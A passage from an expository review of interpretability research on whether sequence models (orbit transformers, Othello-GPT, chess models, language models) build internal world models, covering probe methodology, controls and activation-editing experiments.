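The coin-flip version of the probe wouldn't penalise such a model, since that version depends only on whether two states are the same. The orbit version might penalise it, because the labels are linear functions of masses, positions and velocities.

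In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that transformers can learn to describe an orbit by either its ellipse or the force. They trained small models on simplified orbits, using continuous coordinates with some added noise. When a model was given 100 past positions, a linear function of its activations recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, a linear function recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The models given more positions made better predictions.

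This is less surprising than it sounds, because a network that predicts the next position from only the positions rₜ and rₜ₋₁ has to compute something very close to the force. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜΔt², where aₜ is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass.

Liu and colleagues also blame the way the original model receives coordinates. It divides each axis into 7,000 bins and starts with an unrelated random vector for each, so it has to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. After training, a linear function could recover a bin's location from its vector with an R² of only 0.86. They argue that a model can't compute 1/r² without accurate distances. However, the R² describes only the input vectors, and the model's forecasts are so accurate that later layers must represent locations well in some form.

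Another problem is that the transformer would have to infer a planet's mass from a trajectory that barely depends on it, while the oracle receives the mass. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but planets in the main simulations are so light that their masses hardly affect any orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two labelled observations from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which correctly falls with distance but is still wrong.

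The force arrows for our solar system are the stronger evidence, because the model didn't need to know any masses to predict them. The researchers scaled the forces within each orbit, so the model only had to point the arrows towards the sun and adjust for distance. Its failure is therefore hard to blame on missing information.

Vafa accepts that predicting orbits doesn't require force, and explains in a thread that the comparison with Kepler is meant to show that Newton's laws add little if you only care about orbits. Agents that have an explicit simulator can also do a task well without modelling the world accurately. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found that agents could earn high rewards on simple control problems even when their internal simulators soon went wrong. When the researchers made one of these agents, TD-MPC2, plan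 with its simulator alone, the versions that learned from images did much worse at balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum.

The closest follow-up to the orbit experiment suggests that the failure depends partly on training. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained similar transformers on 100,000 orbits and fine-tuned them with 25 force labels per orbit. They measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine averaged 0.337 with ordinary next-token training and 0.544 when the model was trained to predict movements relative to the star, with an extra objective linking changes in its activations to the planet's movement.

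The improvement held in 13 of 16 cases, and most of it remained when the researchers doubled the star's mass without further fine-tuning. However, the result comes from a single training run of each model. A different model forecast orbits best, so better prediction of orbits didn't bring better learning of forces. Even 0.544 is far from 1 for a task that only requires pointing at the star.

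## Reading the state from a model's activations

In probing, researchers record the model's activations and train a small separate classifier, the probe, to read the state from them. Unlike fine-tuning, probing doesn't change the model.

### How a probe works

For Othello-GPT, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on thousands of games and save the residual stream at one layer after every move, as a vector of 512 numbers.
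2. Replay the games with an ordinary Othello program and label each vector with the true contents of the 64 squares.
3. Train a classifier for each square to predict its contents from the vector, without changing the model's own parameters.
4. Test the classifiers on new games.

The test positions need to come from games that were not used to train the probe. Consecutive positions in a game share most of their discs, so a probe that had memorised one position would do well on the next.

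The simplest kind is a linear probe. For each possible label k, it has a list of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ. Given a vector of activations h, it computes

P(k | h) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

Here wₖ·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The probe picks the label with the highest probability. An Othello square can be empty, hold a disc of the player about to move, or hold the opponent's disc, so a probe for the whole board has 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 weights. Some researchers use a small MLP instead, which can also respond to combinations of activations.

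Even a linear probe can do some of the computation itself. Suppose a network for the four-floor lift stores only the number of ups, u, and the number of downs, d. A linear probe can give floor k the score k(u − d) − k²/2. When the lift is on floor 2, floors 0 to 3 score 0, 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the probe picks floor 2. The probe would be right after every legal history, although the network never subtracted d from u.

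### Controls

A simple control is to train the same probe on an untrained network. Random parameters scramble the input but don't erase it, so a probe can still predict many labels correctly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) cites error rates for MLP probes of 26.2% on an untrained Othello network and 1.7% on the trained one.

Another control tests how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the language model ELMo. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy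 on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP was 0.1 points more accurate on parts of speech but had a much greater capacity to memorise. Low selectivity doesn't show that the model lacks the property, because a probe that could have memorised the answers may still have read them from the model.

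The two controls can also give different impressions of what training added. A linear probe was almost as accurate on an untrained network (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the untrained network (20.6, compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. The objection matters even more for state tracking, where the same move or sentence can lead to different states depending on what came before.

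A better control for state probes keeps the simple regularities and breaks only the link between each state and its particular history. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. In Othello, one could shuffle boards among games of the same length, which would preserve the pattern that later boards have more discs.

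The last control is a baseline that receives only the words or moves. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained linear probes on a model's activations and on lists of Othello moves. Their score is the share of errors a probe removes compared with always guessing the most common contents of each square. Probes scored 0.975 on the trained model's activations and 0.792 on the lists of moves.

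They then removed the rule that trapped discs change colour but kept the usual rule for placing discs. Under these rules, every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a disc's square determines its colour. Probes scored a perfect 1.000 on the trained model, on an untrained one and on the list of moves, so the score is no evidence of what the model learned. This is why Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model excludes states that a simple function can recover from the input.

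When the text is ordinary language, the baseline has to account for word associations. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) re-examined probes that predict the coordinates of places from their names. The baseline used static word vectors, which summarise the words each word tends to appear near. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place's name accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in coordinates, compared with about 88% for the activations of Llama-2-7B.

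Much of this accuracy comes from knowing the country. Giving every place the average coordinates of its country accounts for about 96% of the variation. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the sets of word vectors. Llama therefore contains some information about location that the word vectors lack, but much less than a detailed map. Coordinates don't change the way the contents of a box do, but a probe for those contents could benefit from word associations in the same way.

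### Early evidence from beakers and text games

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) was an early attempt to read changing states from language models. It tested BART and T5 on two kinds of text. Alchemy texts describe the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts record a player's actions in a game with rooms, doors and containers.

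In Alchemy, a linear probe had to predict each beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that first described that beaker. This is possible because BART and T5 process their input in both directions, so activations at an early word can reflect later sentences.

| Method | Alchemy, single beakers | Alchemy, whole states | TextWorld, single entities | TextWorld, whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
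| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 7.6% | 95.2% | 48.7% |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

The 75% for single beakers is less impressive than it looks, since 62.7% of beakers ended with the contents they started with. But even if the probe got all of those right, it must have got about a third of the changed beakers right too. The TextWorld results are stronger, and they are hard to explain by shared wording. For example, closing a chest makes it true that the chest is closed and false that it is open, but the action shares words with only one of these statements.

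The researchers also tested whether the models used this information. They took two Alchemy texts with the same starting contents, one in which the first beaker was emptied and one in which the second was. They copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text's run into the first's, so that both beakers should appear empty. The share of next instructions that made sense with both beakers empty rose from 37.9% to 75.4% for T5 and from 20.4% to 57.7% for BART. This is good evidence that the activations affected what the models wrote, but the test covered only empty beakers. Even the best probe recovered the whole state only about half the time.

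### Keeping the whole state or only what the task needs

A model may not need the whole state to do a task. To count the objects in a box, for example, it doesn't need to know what they are. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) tested whether models keep a full description of a situation or only the parts that help with their task.

The RePlace task gives a model a row of containers, the objects in them and a desired arrangement. The model must produce a series of moves to reach that arrangement. In one example, the model is at a basket that holds a creature and a letter, and only the creature should stay. The best next action is to pick up the letter, and the model can choose it without tracking a crown three containers away.

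The researchers compared three levels of detail:

- General: everything needed to predict how the situation will change after any series of actions.
- Action values: how much each possible action would help or hurt progress towards the goal.
- Best action: only what the model should do next.

They trained small MLP probes to read the facts that belong to each level. Some facts are easier to guess than others, so they converted each score x into a recovery rate, (x − r)/(1 − r), where r is the score of random guessing, and counted negative values as 0. If a probe scores 0.8 and guessing scores 0.5, the recovery rate is 60%.

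Llama 2 13B reached the desired arrangement 3% of the time when given only examples in the prompt, and 88% of the time after fine-tuning. In models that did the task well, the probes recovered the facts relevant to the goal better than they recovered the general description. Models that performed almost at random didn't preserve any of the levels well.

Li, Cao and Cheung argue that Othello can't distinguish between these possibilities, because one can work out most of the board from the full set of legal moves. A network that represented only what it needed to choose a move would therefore look as if it represented the board. Some boards, such as those after the openings E3 and F4, are exceptions, but the results of the inductive bias probe suggest that they are rare.

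The finding that models keep what the task needs is plausible, but the probes read only the activations from which the model predicts its next action. The prompt still contains the initial arrangement, and a transformer can attend to it. A model could leave the crown's location out of these activations and retrieve it from the prompt when needed. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which facts the model has ready for its next action than of which facts it has discarded.

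### A decoder that can do the tracking itself

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) illustrates how much a result can depend on the probe. The study uses stories from bAbI, a set of artificial reading tasks. In these stories, four people move between six rooms and carry three objects. Qwen2.5-7B reads each story, and a decoder must give every object's location after every sentence. The decoder receives the activations from one middle layer at the full stop of each sentence.

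Consider this short story. The last three columns show the state after each sentence.

| Sentence | Mary's location | Who holds the football | Football's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary went to the kitchen. | kitchen | nobody | unknown |
| Mary picked up the football. | kitchen | Mary | kitchen |
| John went to the office. | kitchen | Mary | kitchen |
| Mary went to the garden. | garden | Mary | garden |

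The football changes location in the last sentence, which doesn't mention it. A linear probe can find the new location from the final vector alone only if the model has combined that sentence with the earlier pickup. Across the test stories, the probe was right 42.0% of the time.

Liu's best-known alternative has much more structure. It learns from labels for people's locations and for who holds each object, then computes the objects' locations with a fixed rule that places a held object wherever its holder is and leaves any other object where it was.

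The decoder also learns how states change from one sentence to the next. For each person or object, it looks for the sequence of states y₁, y₂, … with the highest total score:

score = π(y₁) + Σₜ uₜ(yₜ) + Σₜ [A(yₜ₋₁, yₜ) + Bₜ(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)]

Here π scores the starting state, and uₜ scores each possible state from the activations after sentence t. A scores transitions between states in general, for example favoring those where a person stays in the same room. Bₜ adjusts these scores for the current sentence, so the decoder can move Mary after "Mary went to the garden" and leave her in place after a sentence about John.

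| Decoder | Input | Object locations correct |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Qwen activations | 42.0% |
| MLP with sentence-dependent transitions, trained directly on object locations | Qwen activations | 51.5% |
| Intermediate labels and fixed rule, no transitions | Qwen activations | 46.2% |
| Same, with only the general preference A | Qwen activations | 67.4% |
| Same, with sentence-dependent transitions | Qwen activations | 98.1% |
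| Same, without later sentences | Qwen activations | 97.3% |
| Sentence-dependent transitions, intermediate labels and fixed rule | Word vectors of the current sentence | 98.5% |

The ordinary decoder can use later sentences to revise its account of earlier ones. The version that produced the 97.3% result uses only the story so far, so such revision cannot be the main reason for the decoder's success.

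For the last row, Liu replaced Qwen's activations with its input embeddings, the vectors for the words before any layer has processed them. The decoder did just as well, even though these embeddings contain nothing about earlier sentences. It can keep track of the people and objects itself from what happens in each sentence, so its success with Qwen's activations doesn't show that Qwen tracks them.

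Results from other models fit this explanation. The same decoder scored 98.0% with activations from a Qwen model of only 0.5 billion parameters, almost exactly its score with the 7-billion-parameter model. If the score depended on how well the language model tracked the story, the difference would probably be larger.

None of this shows that Qwen fails to track the story. At the third sentence of the example, the model may store that Mary is in the kitchen with the football, or only that John went to the office. It could also keep the events separate, each at its place in the text, and combine them when asked where the football is. The decoder could reach a high score in any of these cases.

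The simpler probes are better evidence of what a single vector contains. With intermediate labels but no transitions, an MLP identified people's locations 50.9% of the time and holders 74.6% of the time. This suggests that the complete state isn't easy to read after every sentence, at least at that layer. But the scores include sentences that directly mention the person or object, and Liu doesn't report how the same probes perform on input embeddings. The linear probe's 42.0% has the same problem, so it is unclear how much of that score comes from tracking.

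A better test would probe only for people and objects that the current sentence doesn't mention, and compare the result with a probe trained on the current sentence's input embeddings. If the probe on Qwen's activations did better, the extra information would have to come from earlier sentences. The test should also probe the activations where the model answers a question, in case the model combines the events only then. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with separate probes for the locations of all objects and for the contents of the box in the question.

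### Reading broken rules from Othello-GPT

Most probes read a state, but a record of the state should also help a model tell which changes the rules allow. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested whether they could detect illegal moves from Othello-GPT's activations. They took positions from legal games and replaced the latest move with one that broke a rule:

- Occupied square: the move places a disc where there already is one.
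- No trapped discs: the square is empty, but the move traps nothing for either player.
- Wrong turn: the move would be legal only for the other player.

The moves before the replaced one stayed the same, so the probe could not use differences in the earlier game. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random illegal move as more likely to be illegal than a random legal one, was 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A probe that also identified the broken rule was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

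Some of these violations can be detected without knowing the state of the board. The four central squares have no tokens, so a move to an occupied square always repeats an earlier token in the list, and checking for repeats would detect it. Surprisingly, the probe identified this category worst. The other two kinds of violation depend on the colours of the discs, so detecting them is better evidence that the activations contain information about the board. But the researchers don't report the same probes on an untrained network or on the list of moves, which would show how much the model contributes to the probes' accuracy.

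The probe may instead separate legal from illegal moves by detecting how unexpected a move was, whether or not the model represents the rule behind it. Othello-GPT learned from random legal games, so it gives legal moves similar probabilities and illegal moves almost none. But the probe can also identify which rule a move broke, which suggests that the activations contain more than surprise.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't need examples of illegal moves. It measures the distance between the activation vectors zₜ₋₁ and zₜ after consecutive moves:

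dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

The detector compares each distance with the usual distance at that point in legal games. It then checks whether the steps for the current move and the next three are unusually short compared with the previous four. Its AUROC was about 0.68 overall, and it was better at detecting moves that trapped nothing (0.76) than moves to occupied squares (0.60).

Using a sparse autoencoder raised the AUROC to about 0.75. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of features from a large set, here 8,192, with only a small share active at once. Several of the eight kinds tested did better than the original activations.

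The detector would still be hard to use in practice. At the threshold the researchers chose for the original activations, it caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones. If one move in 100 were illegal, only about one flagged move in 50 would break a rule. The test also used illegal moves that the researchers inserted, not the model's own mistakes. A model may make a mistake because its internal board is wrong, and the move may then look normal in its activations.

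### What success and failure leave undecided

A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information for that probe to predict the state, but not that the model uses this information. *Decodability is Not Causality* used sparse autoencoders to separate features that only a probe relied on from features that also affected the model's behaviour. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behaviour.

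A probe can find the correct answer in a model's activations when the model answers incorrectly. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia-1.4B lists of six names, each paired with a task, and asked which task belonged to one of the names. The fully trained model got 272 of 400 questions wrong, but a probe's top choice was the correct task on 225 of those 272.

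Being able to read the right answer from a model's activations when its output is wrong doesn't show that the model had the answer and lost it on the way to the output, because the output scores may contain the same information. Suppose a network chooses whichever of two answers, A or B, has the higher score. It always gives A a score of 0, and it gives B a score of −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. The network always chooses A, but B's score shows which answer is right. In a separate test on Pythia's errors, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no sign that the final activations contained more information about the answer than the model's output scores did. The test used only about 20 training examples per answer, so it could have missed a difference.

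A failed probe is also weak evidence that the model lacks the information. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a linear probe's failure shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at the chosen point. The information may be in another layer, at another word, or in a form that requires a more complex probe.

The labels may also describe the state in the wrong terms. Linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations performed close to chance when the discs were labelled "black" and "white", but they worked well when the labels were "mine" (the player about to move) and "theirs" (the opponent). Converting between the two would mean swapping the colours whenever the turn changes, which a linear function can't do. Similarly, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found that a network trained on Sudoku organises its representation of the puzzle around the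 groups of cells that the rules constrain, not around individual cells. A probe trained only to predict each cell's contents might miss this structure.

When a simple probe fails, researchers can try a more powerful one or give the probe activations from the whole history. Either change makes the probe more likely to find a state that the model represents in an unexpected way, but also more likely to compute a state that the model never represented. Liu's decoder, for example, could compute the state from the input embeddings.

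## Editing the stored state to see whether the model uses it

A probe can read a board that has no effect on the model's predictions. Each layer adds its results to the residual stream, and those results can stay there even if no later layer uses them. Suppose the next layer multiplies the residual stream vector h by a matrix of weights W, and changing the contents of one square adds v to h. If Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the layer computes the same thing whatever the square contains. A probe has its own weights, so it may still be able to read the square.

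To find out whether the model uses the board, researchers change the board in the activations and leave the move list alone. As Freeborn notes, a successful edit is evidence that the model's behaviour depends on the information. For Othello, the test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a list of moves and record its predictions.
2. Choose a square whose contents affect which moves are legal.
3. Run the network again on the same list, but change the activations so that a probe reads different contents for that square.
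4. Compare the new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board.

For example, after the moves E3 and D3 in Othello, White has discs on D3, D4 and D5, and Black has discs on E3, E4 and E5. It is Black's turn, and the legal moves are C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6. Suppose we edit the network's stored board so that D4 is black. C4 becomes illegal because it no longer traps any white discs. D2 and D6 become legal because D2 now traps D3 and D6 traps D5. If the network uses the edited board to predict legal moves, its predictions should drop C4 and add D2 and D6; otherwise, they should stay the same.

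No legal game produces this altered board, which has only two white discs. White has one disc after Black's opening move, and White's reply adds a disc and turns over at least one more, so White must have at least three after that reply.

### Edits by gradient descent

Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on Othello-GPT. Their linear probes, which used the labels "black" and "white", misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, compared with 1.7% for their MLP probes at the best layer. For a network trained on championship games, even the MLP probes misclassified at least 9.4%.

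The researchers therefore used the MLP probes to make the edits. Such a probe doesn't supply a single direction that means "D4 is black", so they changed the activations in small steps:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here x is the vector of activations, p(x) is the board the probe decodes from x, B′ is the altered board, L is the error of p(x) relative to B′, and α is the step size. Subtracting the gradient moves the activations towards values that the probe decodes as B′. This is gradient descent, as in training a network, but it changes the activations and keeps the weights fixed.

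When the researchers edited only one layer, the change did not last. In one game, they flipped the disc on C4, and the next layer restored its original colour. They had edited only the activations at the latest move, so later layers could still bring in information about the real board from earlier moves. Repeating the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last kept the disc flipped.

The researchers tested 1,000 altered boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves and counted both the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. On the reachable boards, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. On the unreachable boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

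Because the two lists have the same length, every illegal move takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the network got every move right on at least about 94% of the reachable boards. For the impossible boards, the figure is at least 97%.

The impossible boards are the more demanding test because no training game could have led to one. The network can't have learned which moves usually follow such a board, so its later layers must compute legal moves from the contents of individual squares. But the scoring takes N, the number of legal moves, from the rules, so a network that couldn't determine that number could still get a perfect score.

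The same edits can show which squares a prediction depends on. The researchers changed the stored state of one square at a time and measured how much the probability of a particular move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it predicts good moves and not just legal ones.

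### Edits by adding one vector

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) made a much simpler edit possible by labelling the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". With the new labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75.0% with the old ones.

To change a square, the researchers add the linear probe's weight vector for its new contents:

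x′ = x + αw

In the example, it is Black's turn and D4 is white, so D4's label is "yours". To make D4 black, the edit adds the vector for "D4 is mine". Suppose there were only two activations, with x = (−3, −4) and w = (0.6, 0.8). The probe's score for "mine" is w·x = −5. If α is 8, the new vector is x + 8w = (1.8, 2.4) and the score is 3. One move later it would be White's turn, so making D4 black would require the vector for "yours" instead.

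The table shows the average number of errors before and after each edit. The first two rows come from Li, Hopkins and colleagues, and the others from Nanda and colleagues.

| What the edit changes | Method | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disc's colour, reachable boards | Gradient descent | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| A disc's colour, impossible boards | Gradient descent | 2.59 | 0.06 |
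| A disc's colour | One vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| A disc, leaving the square empty | One vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| The board after move 30 | One vector | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| The record that the last move flipped a disc | One vector | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Adding a vector works as well as gradient descent and is easier to interpret. Gradient descent can combine many small changes in ways that are hard to follow. When adding a vector, the researchers choose a direction in advance and adjust only how far to move along it, but they still had to edit several layers.

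The last row covers a separate signal in the activations that marks which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting this signal for one disc made the network predict moves as if that disc had kept its old colour, although less reliably than editing the stored board directly. The network therefore seems to use a record of both the latest change and the current position.

From about move 30, the network often had all the legal moves right before the layer where a probe could first read the whole board correctly. This suggests that it can find some late moves by simpler means, perhaps because most of the few remaining empty squares are legal. Yet editing the stored board still changed its late-game predictions almost perfectly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have several mechanisms for choosing moves, or that it may make a rough guess in early layers and correct it later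 using the board. In either case, a successful edit doesn't show that the network relies only on the board to find legal moves.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited several squares at once by adding one vector for each, which reduced the average number of errors almost to zero. They counted a move as predicted if its probability was above 1%, so the score no longer depends on knowing how many moves are legal. Edits also worked with a probe that builds each direction from one vector for the square and another for its contents, which suggests that the 192 directions for the board (64 × 3) share a common structure.

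To get these near-perfect scores, Lee and colleagues tried ten strengths for each edited square on every test board, which makes 1,000 combinations for three squares. The results are good evidence that a suitable edit exists, but a single fixed strength might not work as well.

### Which layers use the board

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, tested where in the network the stored board affects the output. They trained Othello networks with one to eight layers and edited one layer at a time. At a point in a game, they chose two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the network on B, but edited its activations so that a probe read the board that A would have produced. They then compared the output with that of an unedited run on A. This comparison is stricter than counting legal moves because it uses the scores for all the moves.

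In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no visible effect in the last two layers, although probes there classified 99.5% of squares correctly. A four-layer network with one attention head per layer gave similar results. The smallest network, with one layer and one head, played legal moves about 95% of the time, and a probe could read the board from it with roughly 91% accuracy, about the same as from the first layer of the larger networks. But in one-layer networks, editing the stored board did not change the predicted moves as it should have.

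Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow networks represent the board but don't use it to choose moves. Their result is a good example of a readable board that the rest of the network doesn't use, but it doesn't show that a one-layer network makes no use of the board at all. If the edit comes after the only layer, only the output step remains, and it scores each move with a weighted sum of the activations. That step is too simple to determine whether a line of enemy discs ends in a friendly one, so the network must do most of the computation for choosing a move before the edit.

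A one-layer network could, for example, use its attention heads to gather information about the board and its MLP to turn that information into moves. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe between the attention heads and the MLP in the first layer of the eight-layer network could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Editing a one-layer network at that point would be a fairer test.

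The same problem affects any edit at the end of a network. *MetaOthello* (2026), which transfers edits between variants of the game, describes a change at the final layer as a late remapping of the output that can't redirect earlier computation.

Hazineh and colleagues suspect that their edits fail late in the game because the network switches to surface statistics. The late-game row in the table counts against this. More likely, their edits were weaker, because they changed only one layer and used an approximate inverse of the probe to find activations that matched the whole target board.

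### Removing a chess piece

Othello-GPT learned from random games, and the early edits worked poorly on the network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that this network had too little data, about 133,000 Othello games, and so trained chess models on 16 million human games from Lichess. Probes identified the contents of up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for untrained networks.

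The edit removes the piece that the model is about to move. For example, if the model is about to move a pawn from C2, the edit subtracts the vector for "my pawn on C2" from the residual stream. Karvonen then samples five moves from the edited model and checks whether they are legal on a board without the pawn. The table shows the share of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

| Model | Real board | Board without the piece |
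|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% does not conclusively show that the edited model treats C2 as empty. Most of the unedited model's failures are moves of the missing piece, so an edit that only made the model less likely to start a move from C2 would also raise the score.

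The scores on the real board help rule this out. In the 16-layer model, 92.0% of moves are legal without the piece but only 85.4% with it, so at least 6.6% are legal only when the piece is gone. In the 8-layer model, the figure is at least 8.6%. Karvonen's example is a queen on D3 moving to C2, which the pawn would have blocked. Suppressing the pawn's own moves could not make that move legal, so moves like this are better evidence that the model uses the edited square.

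The edit is still imprecise. Removing the C2 pawn also made the other pawns harder to read from the activations, and at least 8% of the edited models' moves were illegal on the new board.

Davis and colleagues examined these limits by making nearly 500,000 edits in their 12-layer chess model. Their edit was half as long as the model's normalised activation vector. Much smaller edits had little effect, while edits more than ten times as strong made the output meaningless. An earlier abstract, *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2025), reports that the strength should also fall exponentially as the list of moves gets longer.

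The choice of direction matters just as much. Edits based on linear probes usually made the model's moves fit the altered board, but edits based on sparse autoencoders were barely better than no edit. If Davis and colleagues had tried only sparse autoencoders, they might have concluded that the model doesn't use its stored board. A failed edit therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the state, because the researchers may have changed the wrong direction.

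They also tried adding the model's own activations from six tokens later in the game (three turns, counting each player's separately). The model then put only 62% of its probability on moves that were legal on the later board, and 55% on moves that were legal on the original one. Adding the later activations to the current ones, instead of replacing the current ones, leaves the model with a mixture of two positions, so this result isn't evidence that the later activations were a poor record of the board.

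In one example, Davis and colleagues moved two pawns at once in the model's stored board. After White's pawn goes to e4 and Black's to d5, the model assigns a 75.8% probability to moving the e4 pawn, which can capture on d5. The edit returns Black's d5 pawn to d7 and moves the e7 pawn to e5, which leaves the e4 pawn with no legal move. The model then assigns almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

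The altered board is the familiar position after both players advance their king's pawns two squares, where human players usually bring out a knight. So the edited model chooses a piece that can legally move, but apparently not the one we would expect it to choose after the real opening. Running the unedited model on the real moves would show how closely the edit reproduces the model's normal behaviour, which checking for legal moves alone can't show.

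### Controls for the wrong direction

An edit may change the output only because it disturbs the network. The usual control is to edit with a random vector of the same length, which hardly ever changed the top choice in Davis and colleagues' model. But most random directions may have very little effect, so this control rules out only the possibility that any edit of that size would change the output.

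*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows why a more meaningful control is necessary. It tests whether a chess transformer with 270 million parameters represents pins, where a piece can't move because it would expose its own king. A probe could identify pins, and adding the corresponding direction changed the model's estimate of who was winning. But a nearly perpendicular direction, for the broader idea that a king is in line with a long-range piece, had a larger effect at the same strength. The edits rarely changed the model's recommended move.

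The Othello edits are less vulnerable to this problem because the altered board determines exactly which moves the model should start and stop predicting. In chess, a good control would be to remove a different pawn and check that the model can still move the one on C2, which would show whether the edit affects only the intended piece or pawns in general.

### Right answers through unnatural routes

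An edit can also produce the right answer through a mechanism that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal range. This is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

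Their small example has four activations, a, b, c and d, which feed three units:

- Unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers A if the units add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. To turn a B into an A, the edit adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the average A vector minus the average B vector.

| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
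|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both edits succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is zero for every natural input. Its success is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises an A.

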